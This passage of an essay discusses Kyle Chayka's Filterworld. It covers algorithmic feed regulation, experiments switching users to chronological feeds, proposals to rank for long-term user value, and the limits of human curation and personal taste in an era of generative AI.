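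But the company decides which controls exist and how much they affect the feed, and it can withdraw them. The controls also work by correcting the user's profile, so using them diligently makes the personalised feed more accurate, whereas Article 38 lets users opt out of personalisation altogether.

### What happens when people change feeds

The largest experiment on switching users away from an algorithmic feed took place during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta to study 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some users kept their usual feed and others got a chronological one.

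The chronological feed made people use the platforms less. Facebook participants with the algorithm spent 73% more time there each day than the average American user, while those without it spent 37% more. The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or the other main attitudes they measured.

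The algorithm may still have had an influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may already have shaped whom people followed, and that a temporary change in ranking does not undo this. A chronological feed also contains many posts that other people found through recommendations and then shared.

A newer experiment on X supports this caution. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative. For example, they were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Switching from the algorithmic feed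 to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

The likely reason is that the algorithm showed people conservative activists, whom they began to follow and kept following after the algorithm was gone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes this result and adds another qualification from its own analysis, which examined a whole debate rather than separate individuals. In that analysis, a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated. Its effect on engagement varied, with an increase in about a third of the months studied.

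The asymmetry on X is discouraging for a right to opt out. By the time somebody switches to the chronological feed, the algorithm may already have helped determine which accounts they follow. If Ana follows the tiling account because the platform once recommended it, she will still see its videos after she switches, in chronological order.

However, these experiments measured politics, and Chayka's subject is taste. Someone's view of the war in Ukraine can change in seven weeks while their taste in music stays the same, or the reverse. Neither study measured how many artists people listened to or whether they had become more curious. The experiments also switched only a few thousand people to a different feed, so they could not show how widespread opting out would affect creators. A musician who puts the hook first to do well on TikTok has no reason to stop when a small minority of listeners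 opts out. If Chayka is right that incentives make culture flat, a large share of users would have to opt out before it made much difference.

### Changing what the feed is for

An alternative is to change the default feed. While the DSA was still a proposal, the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), advised that recommender systems should not use profiling by default. The adopted law requires only that the largest platforms offer a feed without profiling as an option.

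The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington where Cooper and Chapman work, takes a different approach in its report *Better Feeds*. It would let platforms go on personalising but have them aim at something better than engagement. Cooper and Chapman explain that a typical system predicts how likely a user is to click, like or share a post, multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

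$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Here each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ is the weight the company gives it. Suppose the platform predicts, as before, a 60% chance that Ana will like the tiling video and a 40% chance that she will like the jazz essay. If it ranks only on likes, the video ranks first, with a score of 0.6 to the essay's 0.4. Now suppose it also predicts the chance that she would say a week later that the post had been worth her time, and that this is 10% for the video and 50% for the essay. If both predictions have a weight of 1, the essay ranks first, with 0.9 to the video's 0.7, even though Ana hasn't changed any settings.

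*Better Feeds* calls this aim "long-term user value", meaning what people want when they stop and think about it. Cooper and Chapman want platforms to pursue it by default, "even (and especially)" where other options exist. They also want companies to disclose the data and weights they use, which would make the "main parameters" disclosed under Article 27 much more informative.

Some evidence suggests that other ranking goals are practical. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered or altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers compared five alternative rankers, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, with the platforms' ordinary feeds. According to the paper's subtitle, the alternatives reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". This study, too, was about politics, but it suggests that a company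 might be able to change its ranking goal without losing its audience.

A better default addresses the weakness Leerssen identified, since it reaches people who click "accept" on everything. But the platform still has to profile Ana to predict what she will value next week, so the approach would not satisfy someone who objects to profiling itself. Somebody also has to decide how to measure value, and a company that earns money from advertising will be tempted to choose a measure that rises with time spent. In the United States, a law that dictated the goal would face the same free-speech objections as other rules on ranking.

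Cooper and Chapman propose long-term holdout experiments to address the problem of measurement. Platforms often exempt a group of users from design changes and compare them with everyone else. If companies had to report the results to regulators over long periods, they would find it harder to hide a change that raised clicks but left people less satisfied. The same comparison could show whether a year of new recommendations had narrowed what people listened to, if someone required platforms to measure it.

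## Can human curation and personal taste take over from the feed?

"Unfortunately, we do not have a constitutional right to personal taste", Chayka writes near the end of his chapter on regulation, so people will also have to change how they find and consume culture. Although a Dutch court can order Meta to remember which feed Ana picked, it can't make her curious about music she has never heard. Much of the rest of the book is about how people might change these habits.

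### A few months without feeds

Chayka took the drastic step of logging out of his social networks one Friday in September 2022, when he had nearly finished the book, and began what he calls his algorithmic cleanse. He had been promising himself for weeks that he would do it. According to MPR News, he gave up Spotify too. He told Fresh Air that Elon Musk's pending purchase of Twitter was already damaging one of his favourite platforms, but leaving still "felt like breaking an addiction".

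At first Chayka missed the motion of scrolling with his thumb. He downloaded apps that let him flip a light switch or sweep a digital floor, which soothed him for a while. He turned to email newsletters for some of his reading, since he had chosen each one and trusted the writers. He also went back to the home pages of newspapers and magazines, with less success. Publishers had come to rely so heavily on social media for readers that their home pages often showed only a few stories and a lot of pictures, and he felt like "an unexpected visitor". The Los Angeles Times review *Are TikTok and Instagram dulling your taste?* adds that he read the columnist David Brooks out of boredom, took fewer photographs, and gained some clarity after a cranky start.

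Chayka's trouble with the home pages is probably the most useful finding. Someone who leaves the feed can't simply return to what came before it, because publishers have let some of it decay. Most of his other observations are about his mood and attention, and he had no way to separate the effects of losing recommendations from those of looking at his phone less. The cleanse lasted a few months, and his job writing about the internet is probably enough to explain why he returned.

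### Taste takes work

Chayka defines taste as "a word for how we measure culture and judge our relationship to it". He thinks everybody has it and that it grows through repeated choices. One interest leads to another, and over time the decisions "compound" into taste and eventually a sense of self. The anime forums of his teens took more effort than a feed does, and he believes avoiding this effort makes people's tastes "flimsier, less hard-won". He looks back to eighteenth-century connoisseurs, amateur collectors who had studied so many pictures that they could tell who had painted a work just by looking at it.

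The idea that a preference is better because it took effort isn't obviously true. Its best support comes from Valerie Peter, a young woman Chayka interviewed. She had never liked legwarmers, but in late 2021 they were all over Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest, and she felt compelled to buy a pair. Afterwards she wanted to be sure that "what I like is what I actually like". Someone who has hunted for a record, compared it with others and argued about it with friends can at least say how they came to like it.

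On reflection, Chayka decided that he had valued the forums mainly for the people. "Someone had to care enough to tell me what they liked", he writes, and he had to trust them enough to give it a try.

### What a curator does

Professionals can do the same for strangers. In Esquire Singapore's *How to Take Back Your Life From Algorithms* (2024), Chayka traced the word "curating" back to ancient Rome and the Catholic priesthood, and said it had always meant taking responsibility for something. A curator researches a work, explains where it came from and puts it beside other works that bring out its meaning. He counts radio DJs and librarians as curators too. A DJ can play two songs that don't obviously belong together and leave the listener to work out the connection, but Chayka thinks the order of an automated playlist has no meaning because nobody intended any.

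Much of a curator's work is dull. Chayka told Olunkwa (2024), in *Kyle Chayka*, that he had imagined curators spent their time thinking up exhibitions, but as a college intern at the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston he spent most of the summer updating a card catalogue of where the museum kept its objects. He concluded that "Curation is a lot of caretaking" and went into criticism instead.

His main example in the book is Paola Antonelli, who joined the Museum of Modern Art in New York in 1994 and is now senior curator in its Department of Architecture and Design. She tries to leave an exhibition's argument "90 percent baked", so that visitors can complete it from their own experience. She sees her job as stimulating "their own critical sense" rather than telling them what is good or bad. Chayka says a feed cannot reproduce this sort of sensitivity.

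He may be right, but context is no longer a good way to tell people from machines, because a chatbot can now supply the background to a Coltrane recording. Responsibility is a better test, because if a DJ plays a 30-minute raga that bores everybody, listeners will trust the DJ's next choice less.

### What Chayka tells people to do

Chayka's simplest advice, in *Escape the algorithm*, is to think hard about a song, novel or film you like, work out why you like it, and explain this to a friend who might like it too. If a friend sent Ana the jazz essay with a sentence about why it was worth reading, she could disagree with the reason, whereas a predicted interest of 40% doesn't give her one. He also recommends reading old magazines at the public library, listening to a weekly show on an independent radio station, and walking through a museum without reading the artists' names. The last suggestion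 seems to conflict with his complaint that feeds strip away context. In his TANK interview with Pini, he proposed borrowing a random book or buying an unfamiliar record.

Chayka also suggests paying services or creators. Idagio streams only classical music and gives far more information about each recording than a general service. The Criterion Channel offers curated art films and series. Bandcamp works like an independent record shop, where listeners buy files or streaming access from the musicians, and on Patreon subscribers pay a creator and see their posts in order. Even before *Filterworld*, Chayka's rule for reading was to pay for the things you want to read and then mostly read those, as Catucci reports in *My Internet*.

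Chayka borrows the economics from Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, who wrote in 2008 that a creator could make a living from 1,000 "true fans" paying about $100 a year each, or $100,000 before costs. A streaming subscription at $10 a month costs a listener $120 a year. At Kelly's rate, that would support one musician, and supporting ten would cost $1,000. Chayka admitted to On the Media that paying artists directly costs more than Spotify and won't buy "an infinity of music".

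Alternative social networks have drawbacks too. Mastodon has smaller audiences, and Chayka warns that people may not find the kind of content they want there and that it lacks "the possibility, or threat, of viral fame". Bluesky users give up less. They can read a chronological feed or add feeds that other people have built, such as one that collects posts about jazz. These custom feeds restore a little human curation because a person decided what each one was for, but software still sorts the posts, and Ana would have to find the jazz feed first.

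Chayka's own habits show how strong the old platforms remain. In a newsletter from early 2026 he listed Bluesky first among his social media accounts, but in the next one he told readers that he was "primarily on X and Instagram". Two years earlier, he had explained to Olunkwa that a new platform needs enthusiastic users, who are hard to attract while a billion people are busy on Facebook and TikTok.

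### Quitting Spotify

In July 2024 Chayka wrote in *The New Yorker* that he had quit Spotify. He felt it had conditioned his listening too much and that the app had steadily got worse. The writer Cory Doctorow, who calls this kind of decline "enshittification", compared Spotify to Walmart, a middleman that creates little itself but greatly influences which products people can get.

Chayka had made this complaint before the column. After Spotify redesigned its app in 2021, he could no longer find his albums by the clicks he was used to. *The digital death of collecting* compares this to having somebody rearrange the critic Walter Benjamin's library every few months. The change reminded Chayka that he was only paying for access to music he didn't own. This problem is separate from bad recommendations, since even a streaming service with superb human curators could move the buttons or lose the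 rights to an album. A file bought on Bandcamp stays where the buyer puts it.

By 2026 Chayka had found more reasons for optimism. In June, on unSILOed Podcast, he discussed newsletters, Patreon and podcasts as places where work for small audiences could still do well. In *RIP Millennial lifestyle brands*, he calls neighbourhood newsletters "a real bright spot" and says that plenty of people pay for them. Brooklyn seems to have one every ten blocks. He also reports that on the newsletter platform Beehiiv, readers click through from neighbourhood newsletters at two and a half times the average rate. Click-through rate measures engagement, and he distrusts such measures elsewhere. The paid subscriptions are better evidence that people value these newsletters.

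### Generative AI and the average

Chayka finished *Filterworld* before ChatGPT came out, but he soon extended the book's argument to AI. In a 2023 *Q&A* with CJR, a journalism magazine, he said that feeds had pushed people towards a standard solution by recommending only certain kinds of content, whereas AI tools tended to "generate that average solution immediately". In January 2024, he told Fresh Air that AI would produce a "complete banal average of what already exists", which to him almost signalled the death of art.

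A model that has learned from a million songs doesn't literally "average" them, and its output depends a good deal on what somebody asks for. Chayka partly concedes this. He told CJR that artists could use AI in challenging ways, and his complaint was partly about the requests, since most people were asking for things like elves from *The Lord of the Rings* dressed as *Star Wars* characters.

His emphasis has also changed as AI tools have improved. In 2023 he called most of the results "very dull and bad so far". In a 2026 column he wrote that "visual perfection is easy to come by", and he borrowed the trend forecaster Emily Segal's word "tasteslop" for the slick images that anyone can now make instantly. His argument no longer depends on AI's work being bad, only on its being easy to make and widespread. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* singles out his 2025 column "A.I. Is Homogenizing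 Our Thoughts" and jokes that he writes "more or less the same thing every week" with his own human mind.

The technology industry has adopted some of Chayka's vocabulary, arguing that personal taste will matter more than ever because machines will do everything except decide what to do. In *Why tech bros are obsessed with "taste"*, Chayka calls this "taste-washing", an attempt to make AI seem humane. He also discusses a *New York Times* poll in which nearly half of respondents preferred passages by AI to passages from well-known literary works. One conclusion, he suggests, is that life online "has warped our ability to exercise taste at all".

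This argument is weak because if choosing the human passage shows good taste and choosing the AI passage shows damaged taste, no result could count against it. The simpler explanation seems to be that many people liked the AI's prose, at least in short passages. They might still care who wrote a novel, but that would be a reason to value human work even when they can't tell the difference.

### When resistance becomes a style

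Some artists and designers have responded to the gloss by making work that looks scrawled or full of mistakes. Chayka has written sympathetically about this "lo-fi rebellion", but he had already told Pini that such movements tend to fail because everyone copies a form of resistance as soon as it becomes popular. He described an Instagram account, run by a woman with French and Japanese roots, that mixed objects from both countries. He liked the look but immediately expected it to be a cliché within a year.

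The lo-fi style seems just as easy to copy, since an image generator can draw a wobbly line on request. Chayka responds that people should make more things themselves, such as drawings, songs or a table. He finds it "cringe" to watch pottery videos on TikTok without making a bowl. Making things avoids the problem fairly well for people who keep what they make, because a bowl in its maker's kitchen doesn't need to look like anything in particular, but it doesn't help a potter who has to find customers.

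### Whose taste, and who has the time?

Praise for curators can easily sound elitist. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer notices that Chayka starts by treating taste as a capacity anyone might have, then drifts towards good taste, which only a few have. He has expressed both views in interviews. He told Esquire Singapore that tastemaking could be pretentious and biased by class, but that he almost felt it had to be defended now that feeds were everywhere, and that anyone could tell a friend why they like a song. He told Pini, "I'm an elitist as far as culture goes," and also said that if an experience of culture broadens someone's view of the world, "you can't really argue with it". The two views are compatible if he means that everyone should take part and that some works are still better than others.

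The bias of the old gatekeepers is a harder problem. MPR News objects that race, gender, class and power also determined what became popular under them, and that Chayka doesn't seriously engage with this. The Rumpus, a literary magazine, adds that institutions still exclude people, citing the recent censorship of critics of Israel such as the artist Samia Halaby and the novelist Viet Thanh Nguyen. Chayka accepts that human gatekeepers were biased, beholden to advertisers and inclined to favour people they knew, but says algorithms have flaws too and asks "which flaws do we prefer?" An editor could champion something strange before it had an audience, which a system that measures popularity can't easily do. That is a real advantage, but writers whom those editors rejected may still prefer the flaws of algorithms.

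Chayka is franker about nostalgia than his critics suggest. In the book he admits that it partly explains his admiration for the internet of his youth, and that teenagers are more open to new experiences whatever technology they use. He also told On the Media that people had feared the camera, recorded music and the radio, but artists kept working and made great things with them. Nobody would now insist on hearing only live music. He claims only that reliance on algorithms has gone far enough for people to want to retreat "a little bit".

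Curation also takes time, and people who work long hours have less of it. Chayka grants that nobody can think deeply about art all day and that passive consumption "has its role". The Rumpus reviewer compares his advice to visit museums and watch less TikTok to "an oncologist prescribing Tylenol", and MPR News calls his remedy a "band-aid". The Rumpus reviewer would go further, with better public spaces, guaranteed health care and paid holidays to give people more energy to resist their phones.

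Chayka's own account of clicking "accept all cookies" out of laziness is the best argument for these critics. Looking for unfamiliar music every week takes much more effort than refusing a cookie. He writes that regaining control "isn't so hard", but he took weeks to begin his own cleanse. He replied on Fresh Air that regulation could help, but that users were responsible for themselves "for the time being". That is reasonable advice for a reader who is already dissatisfied, but it gives little reason to expect that most people will follow it.

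### Can curation serve hundreds of millions?

A human recommendation can reach a wide audience. The Rumpus reviewer discovered Coltrane's "My Favorite Things" through Chayka's book, found it as good as he says, and notes that nobody on her Instagram feed is playing it. The book has appeared in a dozen languages, so other readers may have discovered the music the same way.

Yet Chayka himself writes that curation "can't be fully automated or scaled up" as feeds have been. A famous DJ can reach ten million people, but only by playing them all the same songs, which would do little for variety. Giving people something closer to their own interests would take many more curators. If 500 million people wanted a curator and each curator could serve 5,000, the world would need 100,000. That number isn't absurd, but each listener would have to find a suitable curator among them, and would probably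 want a recommender system to help.

Chayka doesn't really propose abolishing recommendation algorithms. According to *Escape the algorithm*, they provide "a useful service" by separating the 3% of content that might interest someone from the 97% that won't. The revival of city pop, which he admires, needed both record DJs and YouTube's recommendations.

The science magazine Undark criticises the book for overlooking good curators who work inside the feeds, such as Mimi the Music Blogger, who introduces her Instagram followers to new rap artists. Later in 2024 Chayka wrote a column about people like her. In a passage Audrey Watters quotes in *The Extra Mile*, he writes that these curators, "guided by their own cultivated sense of taste", bring their audiences news of fashion, books, music, food or film.

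Curators who post on social media still depend on the platform to show their posts, and Chayka complained to Esquire Singapore that such voices "get lost in the feed". A newsletter avoids that problem because it goes to everyone who has signed up. A listener could find a jazz critic on Instagram, subscribe to the critic's newsletter, and hear about new records every week without giving up the feed.
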